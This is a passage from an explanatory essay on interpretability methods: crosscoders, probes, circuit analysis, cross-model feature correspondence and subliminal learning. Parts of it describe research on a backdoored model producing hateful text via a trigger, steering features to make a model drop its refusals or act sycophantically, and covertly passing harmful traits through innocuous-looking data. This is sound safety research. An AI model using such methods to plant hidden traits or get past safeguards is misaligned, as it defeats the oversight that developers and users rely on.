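Intervening on the features gave clearer evidence. When the researchers strengthened one of them in the changed model, the model produced the hateful sentence without the tag. Doing the same in the ordinary model never produced it. Setting that feature to zero didn't stop the behaviour, but doing so for between 10 and 200 similar features did. Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method is good at finding relevant features but also picks out many irrelevant ones, so each needs a test of this kind.

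### Features that come and go during training

The same tools can follow features through the original training. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints from three language models with about a billion weights each. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and covered the middle layer. The models' task was to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject, as in "the dogs bark".

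For each checkpoint, they estimated how much switching a feature off would change the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the size of this effect by the total for all the checkpoints in the set. If the effects at three checkpoints are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The following table shows some results for Pythia-1B after training on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

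| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the letters "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", usually as a singular noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, the level of guessing, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, then stayed nearly level through 286 billion. The features behind it kept changing during that plateau, as detectors for particular strings of letters gave way to more grammatical ones.

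These shares measure a feature's influence on one task, not whether the feature is present. The feature for "man" had almost no influence at 4 billion tokens, but the model may have represented the word throughout without using it to choose the verb. The calculation also ignores whether an effect helps or harms. A feature that helped at one checkpoint and did equal harm at another would get a share of 0.5 for each, the same as a feature whose effect never changed.

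In BLOOM, a multilingual model, important features at the earliest checkpoint often served a single language; one, for example, detected main verbs only in English. Later checkpoints relied more on features that several languages shared, though Hindi and Arabic had fewer of these. Bayazit and colleagues describe the early features as merging, but their evidence shows which features gained or lost influence, so new features could instead have replaced the old ones. They also acknowledge that their feature labels are partly subjective.

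### Whether fine-tuning reuses old circuits

A feature can survive while the circuit that uses it changes, though early studies suggested that circuits mostly survive too. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) summarises two of these studies, both from 2024. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning small models made a minor addition to their existing abilities. Prakash and colleagues studied how a language model tracks which thing has which property, and found that the same components did the same job after fine-tuning, but more strongly.

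In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that such studies often used tasks the parent already did well. GPT-2, for example, gets about 98% on completing a sentence with the right name. They instead fine-tuned models on arithmetic and other mathematical tasks that the parents did poorly, and identified the circuit at each of several checkpoints by keeping the 5% of connections that most affected the answer. Most of the components stayed in the circuit, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components. The early layers changed least.

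Their measure makes components look somewhat more stable than they are, because a component can lose most of its connections and still count as part of the circuit if one remains among the top 5%. Even so, the contrast with the earlier studies makes sense. A model that can already do a task needs only to do it more reliably, whereas one that can't may have to connect its parts in new ways. So E3 probably still uses much of E1's machinery for ordinary photographs and has changed more in how it handles medical scans.

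Some abilities don't fit either pattern. Tsatsos cites a 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues, who found that the way a model computes refusals depends on the training method, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism.

*TuCo* (2025) proposes a way to measure what fine-tuning contributes without finding any circuits. The method feeds the same activity into corresponding layers of parent and child and subtracts the parent's output from the child's. If the parent's layer adds 3 to some number in the activity and the child's layer adds 5, fine-tuning contributed 2. The paper motivates this by treating the child as the parent's circuits plus some new ones. But the result would also be 2 if fine-tuning had strengthened an old circuit, so the measure shows how much a layer has changed but not whether it has a new mechanism.

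### Reusing a parent's probes and dictionaries

If a successor model works much as its parent did, tools made for the parent should still work on it. Tsatsos tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property of the input from a model's internal activity. He trained probes to recognise unsafe requests in four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each.

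One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was a "distilled" reasoning model. The word "distilled" can mislead, because the weights of DeepSeek's distilled models come from the base models, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on text from its own model R1.

In the successors, the direction from safe to unsafe requests had turned by 17° to 35°, yet the probes worked almost as well as before. Their AUC for telling unsafe requests from safe ones changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the requests used to build the probes, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set.

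Suppose, for example, that unsafe requests lie at 1 along the probe's direction and safe ones at −1, with the boundary at 0. If the model's direction turns by 30°, the requests move to 0.87 and −0.87, which are still on the correct sides. A cosine similarity well below 1 may therefore make no practical difference to a probe.

A probe's faults can also transfer with it. On the independent set, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. In both the parent and the successors, the probes were responding partly to alarming language.

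How well a probe works on later checkpoints also depends on its type. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict a model's performance, training them on early checkpoints and applying them to later ones. One type still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint, while another's fell from 0.67 to 0.56, little better than chance.

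Results for feature dictionaries are similarly mixed. Tsatsos reports a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues in which a dictionary made for the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, while one made for the chat model preserved 99.01%. A dictionary for the first version of Gemma 2B transferred poorly.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied dictionaries for two other Gemma models to pruned versions of those models. It compared magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, with Wanda, which also considers how active each weight's input is.

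| Model | Pruning | Share of activity the dictionary fails to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | none | 1.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% of weights | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | magnitude, 50% of weights | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% of weights | 28.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | magnitude, 30% of weights | 36.9% |

The two methods removed the same number of weights from each model but had very different effects, so the amount of pruning alone is a poor predictor of whether a dictionary will transfer.

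Accurate reconstruction of a model's activity also doesn't prove that the features have kept their roles. Tsatsos reports that Galichin and colleagues found in 2026 that dictionaries for base models reconstructed the activity of chat models only 7% to 8% less well, but the features were active in different patterns. For example, a feature that used to respond to wheels might now respond to them only indoors, and the dictionary could still describe the activity accurately.

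### Checking an old finding before applying it to E3

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* notes that a base model's weaknesses can pass to its descendants through fine-tuning. Suppose a researcher has found that E1 misses wheelchairs because a feature in layer 9 responds to large spoked wheels and makes the encoder's output resemble its output for a bicycle. The auditor wants to know whether this explanation also holds for E3.

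| Check | What the auditor does | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| layout and inputs | confirms that E3 has E1's layers and prepares pictures in the same way | she can't match parts by position, or the two encoders aren't receiving the same input |
| behaviour | runs E1's wheelchair photographs through E3 | E3 no longer has the fault, or now makes a different mistake |
| response | compares how active E1's wheel direction is in both encoders on the same photographs | the feature has turned, weakened or started to respond to something else |
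| presence and direction | trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on both encoders, then uses latent scaling and cosine similarity | E3 may have lost the feature or represent it differently |
| effect | switches the feature off in both encoders and counts the bicycle errors | the old explanation doesn't hold for E3 |
| control | switches off other, equally active features | the drop in errors may come from general damage to the encoder |

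She should first test E3's behaviour, which is easy to do, and stop if it recognises wheelchairs reliably. If the fault remains, she should switch the feature off and judge the explanation mainly by whether the feature still causes the errors, not by whether its direction has changed. If switching it off has no effect in E3, she should also try switching off similar features together with it, because Bricken and colleagues found that removing a single feature can be insufficient.

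All the experiments above used language models. The methods require only recordings of a model's internal activity, so they should also work on image encoders, but the auditor shouldn't reuse the thresholds from those experiments. She could set her own by comparing E1 with a copy fine-tuned briefly on E1's original photographs, which would show how much the directions of features shift when little of importance has changed.

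The auditor also has to limit her conclusion to the kinds of pictures she tested. The researcher explained how E1 handles photographs, so even if E3 passes every check, the auditor has learned nothing about how E3 handles medical scans.

The result may also fall between these extremes. Suppose each encoder mistakes 100 wheelchairs for bicycles, and switching off the feature corrects 80 of these errors in E1 but only 30 in E3. The old explanation then accounts for only some of E3's errors, and the auditor has to look for another cause of the rest, perhaps one that arose during the training on medical scans.

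## Comparing components in models with no common ancestor

E4 has the same architecture and training data as E1 but none of its weights. If E4 also misses wheelchairs, the auditor may want to know whether the researcher's explanation of E1's fault holds for E4. She can't find the matching unit by its position, because the two models started from different random weights and their units are in unrelated orders. She first has to decide what would make a part of E4 the counterpart of a part of E1.

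### Five kinds of correspondence

Researchers who generalise from one language model to another need to know which components correspond. Suppose a researcher finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model link adjectives to the nouns they describe. If the model were retrained from a different random start, there would be no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this again, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks which parts of such a finding could carry over. He proposes five axes of correspondence, modelled on the ways neuroscientists match cells in different brains.

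| Axis | Two components correspond if |
|---|---|
| functional | they pass the same test of function, for example because removing either one changes its model's behaviour in the same way |
| developmental | they appear at similar points in training |
| positional | they are at a similar depth, counted in layers or as a fraction of the whole network |
| relational | they connect to other components in similar ways |
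| configurational | their weights lie in a similar region of the space of possible weights |

Trott thinks only the functional axis is strictly necessary for saying two circuits do the same thing. The other axes can strengthen the claim or show exactly where two models differ. A match on function alone would make two components analogues in Owen's sense. A match on the relational axis comes closest to showing a shared mechanism, because that axis concerns how the parts work together.

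### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains the name "Ada Byron" and later the word "Ada" again, the head raises the probability that "Byron" comes next.

The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each word to the position of the next word. The position of "Byron" therefore contains information about "Ada". When the model reaches the second "Ada", the induction head attends mostly to positions that contain this information, and copies "Byron" forward from there. The two heads together form an induction circuit.

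Trott considers induction heads a promising case for comparison between models. Researchers have found heads that meet the functional definition in models of various sizes. These heads develop similarly during training and tend to occupy similar relative positions. They also match on the relational axis, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the definition of an induction circuit already includes a previous-token head. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott says he knows of no study of the configurational axis for induction heads.

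Induction heads might arise independently because texts often repeat names and phrases, so a model that can continue a repetition makes fewer errors in training. This makes them an unusually favourable case for finding the same component in unrelated models. A feature that responds to spoked wheels is useful for far fewer inputs, so there is less reason to expect every image encoder to develop it.

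### When and where previous-token heads appear

Trott tested two of the axes, the developmental and the positional, on previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. For each size he compared nine models trained on the same data from different random seeds, so any two models of the same size are related as E1 and E4 are.

He gave all 36 models sentences from ten English stories and repeated the measurement at 16 points in training. For each head, he calculated the average share of attention that a token gives to the token just before it:

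*R* = [*A*(2, 1) + *A*(3, 2) + … + *A*(*n*, *n* − 1)] / (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the sentence, and *A*(3, 2) is the share of the third token's attention that goes to the second. If a sentence has five tokens and the four shares are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, the head scores 0.8.

In all four sizes, heads with high scores began to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Trott fitted a single curve to predict the highest score in each model at each checkpoint from the number of training steps alone. The curve accounted for 95% of the variation in these scores (R² = 0.95). The average correlation between the curves of two models was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the scores rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher peaks.

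The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, and later layers gave less attention to the previous token on average, but overall agreement was low.

The R² of 0.95 is less impressive than it sounds because every model starts with low scores and ends with at least one high-scoring head, so much of the variation is the difference between early and late checkpoints. The curve also follows only the best head in each model, so it doesn't show whether two models have the same number of high-scoring heads. Trott acknowledges that he chose a simple component and closely related models, reasoning that if mechanisms can't be compared even there, comparisons elsewhere are unlikely to work.

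The study also measures only where a head directs its attention. A head can attend only to the previous token and still pass on nothing that affects the model's predictions. Establishing the heads' function would require switching them off in each model and checking whether the predictions change in the same way.

### Translating between two networks

The auditor can't determine from timing and depth whether E1's wheel feature has a counterpart in E4. To find out, she needs a way to translate one encoder's activity into the other's. Model stitching does this with a small trained layer, usually a linear map.

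Suppose E1 represents wheels by the direction (1, 0) and snow by (0, 1), while E4 represents wheels by (0, 2) and snow by (1, 0). A picture with two units of wheels and one of snow produces the activity (2, 1) in E1 and (1, 4) in E4. The map from E1 to E4 swaps the two numbers and then doubles the second. An engineer can find such a map by recording both encoders' activity on the same pictures and minimising the squared error of the translation. She can then feed E1's translated activity into the later layers of E4 and check whether the combined network still labels pictures correctly.

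The map has to be simple, because a large network placed between the two halves could learn to detect wheels by itself, and its success would then reveal little about E1. Even with a linear map, good results show only that E1's activity contains the information E4's later layers need, not that E1 uses it in the same way.

A map from one system to another may fit well even when the reverse map fits poorly. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams points out that an artificial network's activity may predict brain recordings very well while the recordings predict the network's activity poorly. Geometric measures, which compare the overall arrangement of two systems' responses, give the same result in both directions. Williams recommends reporting several measures, because different measures suit different questions and more than 30 are in use. The auditor should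 at least fit maps from E1 to E4 and from E4 to E1.

### Separating shared features from exclusive ones

A crosscoder learns one list of features for two models, but the standard version favours shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tried to correct this with a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. It divides the list in advance into features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. Its loss is:

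loss = ‖*x*ₐ − *x̂*ₐ‖² + ‖*x*ᵦ − *x̂*ᵦ‖² + an auxiliary term

Each model's rebuilt activity (*x̂*ₐ for A, *x̂*ᵦ for B) uses only the features reserved for that model and the shared ones. Every feature reserved for A has a direction of length zero in B, so errors in rebuilding B's activity can't pull that feature towards something the two models share. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the method to a bilingual dictionary with separate sections for words that have no translation.

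The researchers choose how many of the crosscoder's features are in each section. With 131,072 features and 5% reserved for exclusive ones, the crosscoder will have thousands of "exclusive" features even if the two models hardly differ, so the number of them doesn't measure how different the models are.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the middle layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of recordings. They found a feature exclusive to Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do, and strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it made Llama assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect.

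The researchers repeated the training to see whether these features would recur. The party feature appeared in all five runs. The American exceptionalism feature appeared in two of the three runs that differed only in their random seed, and in four of the five runs overall, including the two with smaller exclusive sections.

To check that the shared features correspond, Jiralerspong and Bricken used steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activity to change its behaviour. They used a separate method to find vectors for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour in Llama. None closely matched any single feature in the crosscoder, and the highest cosine similarity was 0.38.

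They then translated each vector into Qwen's activity. They found the shared features whose directions in Llama were most similar to the vector and averaged those features' directions in Qwen, weighted by similarity. For example, if two features have similarities of 0.4 and 0.2, and their directions in Qwen are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the translated vector is about (0.67, 0.33). Adding the translated sycophancy vector to Qwen produced flattery much like Llama's.

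This is stronger evidence than a correlation between recordings, because it predicts the effect of an intervention in one model from an intervention in the other. It doesn't show that the two models have the same mechanism for flattery, since the circuits that produce the direction and those that respond to it could differ between the models.

To test the exclusive features, the researchers translated each feature's direction into the other model using a stitching map trained separately from the crosscoder. They then steered both models and asked Claude Opus 4.1 to rate how similar the resulting behaviour was, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a feature with an identical effect in both models scores 1 and one whose effect doesn't transfer at all scores 5. Features from the dedicated sections scored 5 more often than the most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder,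 many of which scored 1. Shared features scored almost the same in both kinds of crosscoder.

A score of 5 may mean that the second model lacks the feature, or that a linear map can't find it. Jiralerspong and Bricken apply "exclusive" to the representation, not the concept. Llama may have the concept of alignment with the party without having a single direction that controls it.

In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, the dedicated version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. In most cases it also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it listed as exclusive. The researchers consider the extra false positives worth accepting in safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than a false alarm. They are more of a problem for someone who wants to show that E4 *lacks*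 a component of E1, because the method is more likely to make a shared feature look exclusive.

They also found a feature for alignment with the party in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B when they compared it with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They count this as a replication of the Qwen result, but the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B and may have inherited the feature, so the finding isn't independent evidence that Chinese developers' models converge on such a feature.

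### One behaviour, many circuits

Comparing the mechanisms of two models assumes that each model has a definite mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was on. The researchers found 85 circuits in it, each of which always gave the right answer when the rest of the network was removed.

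The circuits also had about 536 interpretations each, on average. One can tell whether exactly one input is on by checking that at least one is on but not both, or by checking whether the first is on without the second or the second without the first. The researchers looked for these two procedures in the network's activity and found 159 ways to locate them, all of which passed the standard causal test perfectly.

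The median number of explanations, counted as interpreted circuits, rose from 38 in networks with two units per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so the problem may be less severe in large models, which learn many tasks. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to demonstrate it.

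Evidence from real language models suggests it doesn't disappear. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete a sentence with the right name, and penalised any overlap with circuits they had already found. Two of these circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each completed every test sentence correctly with all other connections set to zero, yet they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 2%. Across 20 such circuits, only 11 of 7,382 connections appeared in all of them.

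Those 11 connections contained a chain of three that achieved 86.7% accuracy alone. Removing any one of the three from the complete model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues treated the two sentence patterns in the test as separate tasks, they also found working circuits for each that used none of the three connections. Whether the chain was indispensable therefore depended on whether the patterns were treated as one task or two.

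If one model contains several circuits for a task, a search may find different ones in E1 and E2 even though their weights are equal, so different circuits are poor evidence of different mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* from 75 circuits in five Pythia models. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, much as induction heads do, with common words in some tests and rare words in others.

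The models seem to handle common and rare words in the same way, although the circuits for them had different connections. Circuits found with one kind of word also worked on the other. Connections that appeared for most kinds of word were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model, and the researchers could exchange internal activity between the two cases without disrupting the computation. They also trained small networks that used two different rules, and their tests correctly distinguished the rules.

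Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found less reassuring results for GPT-2 on the name task. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published search settings, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late ones. The circuits' behaviour also agreed barely more than chance, scoring 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

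The two studies conflict less than they appear to, partly because Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method and varied the words, while Mahale varied the method. A third of Mahale's circuits also had only ten connections, which in many cases may have been too few to capture the whole computation. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, they led to more consistent conclusions than random ones did. Still, two auditors could easily disagree about the same model if they chose different but reasonable settings.

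Some search methods are more repeatable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method for image models that combines results from many sets of examples, each with some examples deleted. In 40 runs with different seeds, any two circuits for the same class of picture overlapped by more than 95%. This repeatability makes it easier to compare E1 with E4, but a different circuit might still explain the behaviour equally well.

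Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several valid explanations may not matter if each one correctly predicts the effects of interventions. This suits the auditor, because she needs to know what would correct E4's errors more than she needs a single explanation. If she does compare circuits, she should run the same search twice on E1. If the two circuits it finds differ from each other as much as E1's circuit differs from E4's, she has found no evidence that the encoders work differently.

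### Dictionaries from different seeds

Feature dictionaries raise a similar problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds. The dictionaries shared 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

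The disagreement matters less than this figure suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with a new seed. The features that reappeared accounted for most of the success in rebuilding the activity and preserving the model's predictions. Most of the others responded to rare details of spelling or wording and had little effect individually.

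Many of these unstable features belong to stable groups. Suppose a model represents the shape of wheels in a plane, a flat two-dimensional part of its activity space. One dictionary may describe the plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The pairs share no direction, but any point in the plane can be written as a combination of either pair. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in artificial data, where dictionaries recovered the right group of directions but divided it differently with each seed.

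If the auditor can't find an individual feature in E4 that corresponds to E1's wheel feature, she should check whether a small group of E4's features does.

### Whether large models converge

If true, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) would give a general reason to expect such counterparts. It holds that more capable models represent the world in more similar ways, even when their architectures and training data differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for this convergence overwhelming, but adds that the similarity also depends on which inputs researchers use to measure it.

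One common measure compares nearest neighbours. Suppose E1's activity for a picture of a wheelchair is most similar to its activity for pictures of a pram, a bicycle and a shopping trolley, while the three nearest neighbours in E4 are a pram, a bicycle and an armchair. The two models share two of the three neighbours, so the overlap for this picture is 2/3. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of pictures at once.

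*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, challenged the evidence from such scores, because a model's size and the way researchers combine scores from many layers can both inflate them. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues calculated how similar two models would look by chance, by shuffling one model's inputs so that they no longer matched the other's. After this correction, the rise of CKA with model size largely disappeared, but the rise in neighbour overlap remained. Larger models were more alike in which inputs they represented as close to each other, but not in how close those inputs were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises these findings.

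*From Plato to Aristotle*, a reply from October 2026, argues that the correction itself may have removed the trend in CKA, because it was applied to the highest score among many layers. On this view, whether models converge in their overall arrangement is still an open question. The paper also argues that the two sides disagree partly because they use different criteria, some stricter than others.

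Some of the similarity doesn't come from learning, since two networks with similar architectures can score highly before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. The agreement that remained after training was mostly in how models process their inputs rather than in how they reach a decision.

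*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that its results fit a real but architecture-dependent convergence. For most of the models it tested, the convergence seemed closer to shared statistics of the training text than to a deeper common understanding. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence for the hypothesis also fits the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

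The weaker claim is enough for the auditor because E1 and E4 share an architecture and a set of photographs, which makes similar structures likely whether or not all capable models converge on one representation of the world. For the same reason, a high CKA score between them would be weak evidence that they detect wheelchairs in the same way. She should compare it with the score for two untrained encoders of the same design.

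### What the auditor can claim about E4

Whether E1 and E4 count as the same component depends on the level of description, as it did for the small networks P and R. The auditor has not tested the encoders but could expect roughly the following.

| Level of description | What would have to match | Expected verdict for E1 and E4 |
|---|---|---|
| weights and unit numbers | the same values in the same places | different |
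| connections in a circuit | the same connections, once the units are paired | unclear, because searches of one model can disagree |
| single features | one feature in E4 for each feature in E1 | the same for some features, probably the more influential ones |
| groups of features | corresponding groups, after a linear map | probably the same for common visual patterns |
| similarity between pictures | mostly the same nearest neighbours | probably the same, but this says little about any one component |
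| effects of interventions | corresponding changes correct corresponding errors | unknown until someone tests it |

The last row matters most for the wheelchair fault. To test it, the auditor could train a linear map from E1's layer 9 to whichever layer of E4 it predicts best, since the counterpart may be at a slightly different depth. She would then translate E1's wheel direction into E4, remove it from E4's activity, and count the wheelchairs that E4 still labels as bicycles. As a control, she should remove several random directions of equal strength.

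Suppose removing the wheel direction corrects 80 of E1's 100 errors, removing its translation corrects 60 of E4's 90, and removing a random direction corrects about 5. She could then say that the same kind of feature causes most of these errors in both encoders, but not that the same circuit produces the feature or that E4's other faults have the same causes as E1's.

If removing the translated direction corrects no errors, the map may be wrong. She can check it with a feature whose effect she knows in both encoders, such as one for snow. If the map translates that feature correctly, E4 probably misses wheelchairs for a different reason, perhaps because it relies on the seated person's posture.

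## Deciding when descent and mechanism disagree

In the examples from the last two sections, the wheel feature explains most of E1's wheelchair errors and two thirds of E4's, but less than a third of E3's. E3 descends from E1, while E4 has no weights from it, so someone who knew only the lineage would have expected the feature to explain more of E3's errors than E4's.

### The four combinations

| | Same mechanism as E1 | Different mechanism |
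|---|---|---|
| Descends from E1 | E2, and E3 if the old explanation still holds | E3 if the training on medical scans replaced the mechanism |
| Doesn't descend from E1 | E4 or E5 if the same kind of feature causes the errors | E4 or E5 if something else causes them |

Only E2's place in the table is certain, and the auditor has to test the others. Descent and mechanism disagree if E3 has lost the mechanism, or if E4 or E5 has it without any copied weights.

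Each placement in the table applies to one component and one behaviour. For example, E3 may detect edges exactly as E1 does but confuse wheelchairs with bicycles for a new reason. The boundary between the columns is also partly a choice. If a feature causes 30 of 100 errors, the mechanism is only partly the same, so the auditor should report that figure along with the verdict.

### Whether a distilled model is a descendant

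E5 is the hardest encoder to place because its weights depend on E1's outputs, but none were copied from E1. The definition of descent used so far excludes E5, but there are good arguments both for and against counting it as a descendant.

The best argument for counting E5 as a descendant is that excluding it makes descent depend on a technical detail that may not matter to anyone affected. A company that wants E1's abilities without E1's licence can label a million pictures with E1 and train a new network on the results. E1's owner loses about as much as if the company had copied the file. The auditor may not care either, because a fault in E1's outputs can reach E5 through training as surely as it reaches E2 through copying. On Millikan's account of copying, E5 reproduces some of E1's outputs.

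Thakur and Khoury, by contrast, classify a student trained from fresh weights as unrelated to its teacher "even if it mimics the outputs perfectly". Their method is meant to distinguish inherited weights from similar behaviour, and a definition that counted imitation as relatedness would not make that distinction.

A stronger objection is that the claim "E5 descends from E1" can't be broken down into claims about their parts. Every layer of E3 comes from a particular layer of E1, but no layer of E5 does, and E5 could even have half as many layers. An auditor therefore can't use the claim to find out what became of E1's layer 9.

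Counting any training on another model's outputs as descent would also make most new chatbots descendants of most popular older ones, because language models learn from web pages and other language models wrote some of those pages. A supporter of counting imitation could reply that copying comes in degrees too, since Thakur and Khoury say that averaging two models gives the result partial lineage from each. But each parent's share in a merge is a definite number that an investigator can often recover from the weights. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how much of a chatbot comes from machine-written pages.

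Recording training on another model's outputs separately from descent is clearer. DeepSeek's distilled models need both entries because they combine copied weights with training on text R1 generated. A licence or an investigation can then cover either relation or both. How much an auditor can predict from training on outputs depends on what a model can pick up from them, and experiments on this have had surprising results.

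### Learning a trait from unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a model can acquire a trait from another model's outputs even if the outputs seem unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Nature* published their paper, "Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data", in 2026.

The main experiment uses two copies of one language model. The researchers tell one copy, the teacher, to love a certain animal and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers such as 378, 232, 489, 550. A program discards every answer containing anything except numbers and separators. The researchers then fine-tune the other copy, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers without showing it the instruction. Finally, they ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

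OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano named the owl in about 12% of its answers before training on numbers from a teacher told to love owls, and in about 60% afterward. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such change. Cloud and colleagues also used a teacher that gave harmful advice after they trained it to write insecure code. Although they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, close to 10% of the student's answers to ordinary questions were harmful, compared with less than 1% for control students.

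The student in these experiments descends from the model that the teacher runs on, as E3 descends from E1. But the student's love of owls came through the numbers rather than the copied weights, because the model had no such preference without the instruction. When Cloud and colleagues used different models as teacher and student, the transfer mostly failed. The main exception was between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share their starting weights.

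One of their experiments is closer to E5's case. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and gave each network three extra outputs that had no meaning. A student learned to imitate only a teacher's extra outputs, and only on pictures of random noise. It then recognised more than half of real digits correctly, provided it had started from the same random weights as the teacher. A student with a different random start didn't benefit.

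A toy network with two adjustable weights, *a* and *b*, shows how a shared start could have this effect. Suppose the network's liking for owls equals *b*, its number output equals *a* + *b*, and both weights start at 1 in teacher and student. Training the teacher to like owls raises its *b* to 2, so its number output rises from 2 to 3. Training the student to output 3 as well raises both of its weights to 1.5, because they affect the sum equally. The student's liking for owls therefore rises from 1 to 1.5, although it was trained only on numbers.

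In a student from a different random start, the number output might depend on *a* − *b* instead. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, training the student to output 3 raises *a* to 3.5 and lowers *b* to 0.5, so this student ends up liking owls less.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result. If teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights have changed only slightly since, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs. The proof doesn't give the size of the effect in a real language model.

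### What the student acquires

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the trait inside Qwen and Gemma models. They found that the teacher's instruction acts mostly like a steering vector, shifting the model's internal activity in one direction. Training on the numbers shifted the student's activity in nearly the same direction.

Interventions supported this account. When the researchers replaced the student's activity along its new direction with the original model's, more than half of the trait disappeared. When they removed the teacher's direction while the teacher was writing the numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. They also tested 16 animals in Qwen. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the teacher's direction to the model's activity had no effect on its preferences, and none of these four preferences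 passed to a student.

A student can acquire part of its teacher's mechanism from the teacher's outputs alone. The paper argues that this rarely works between different models because each model represents concepts in different directions. Adding OLMo's own direction for a trait to its activity made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen teacher with that trait.

Transfer seems to depend mostly on rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens, according to work by Schrodi and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). When the researchers left these positions out of training, most of the effect disappeared.

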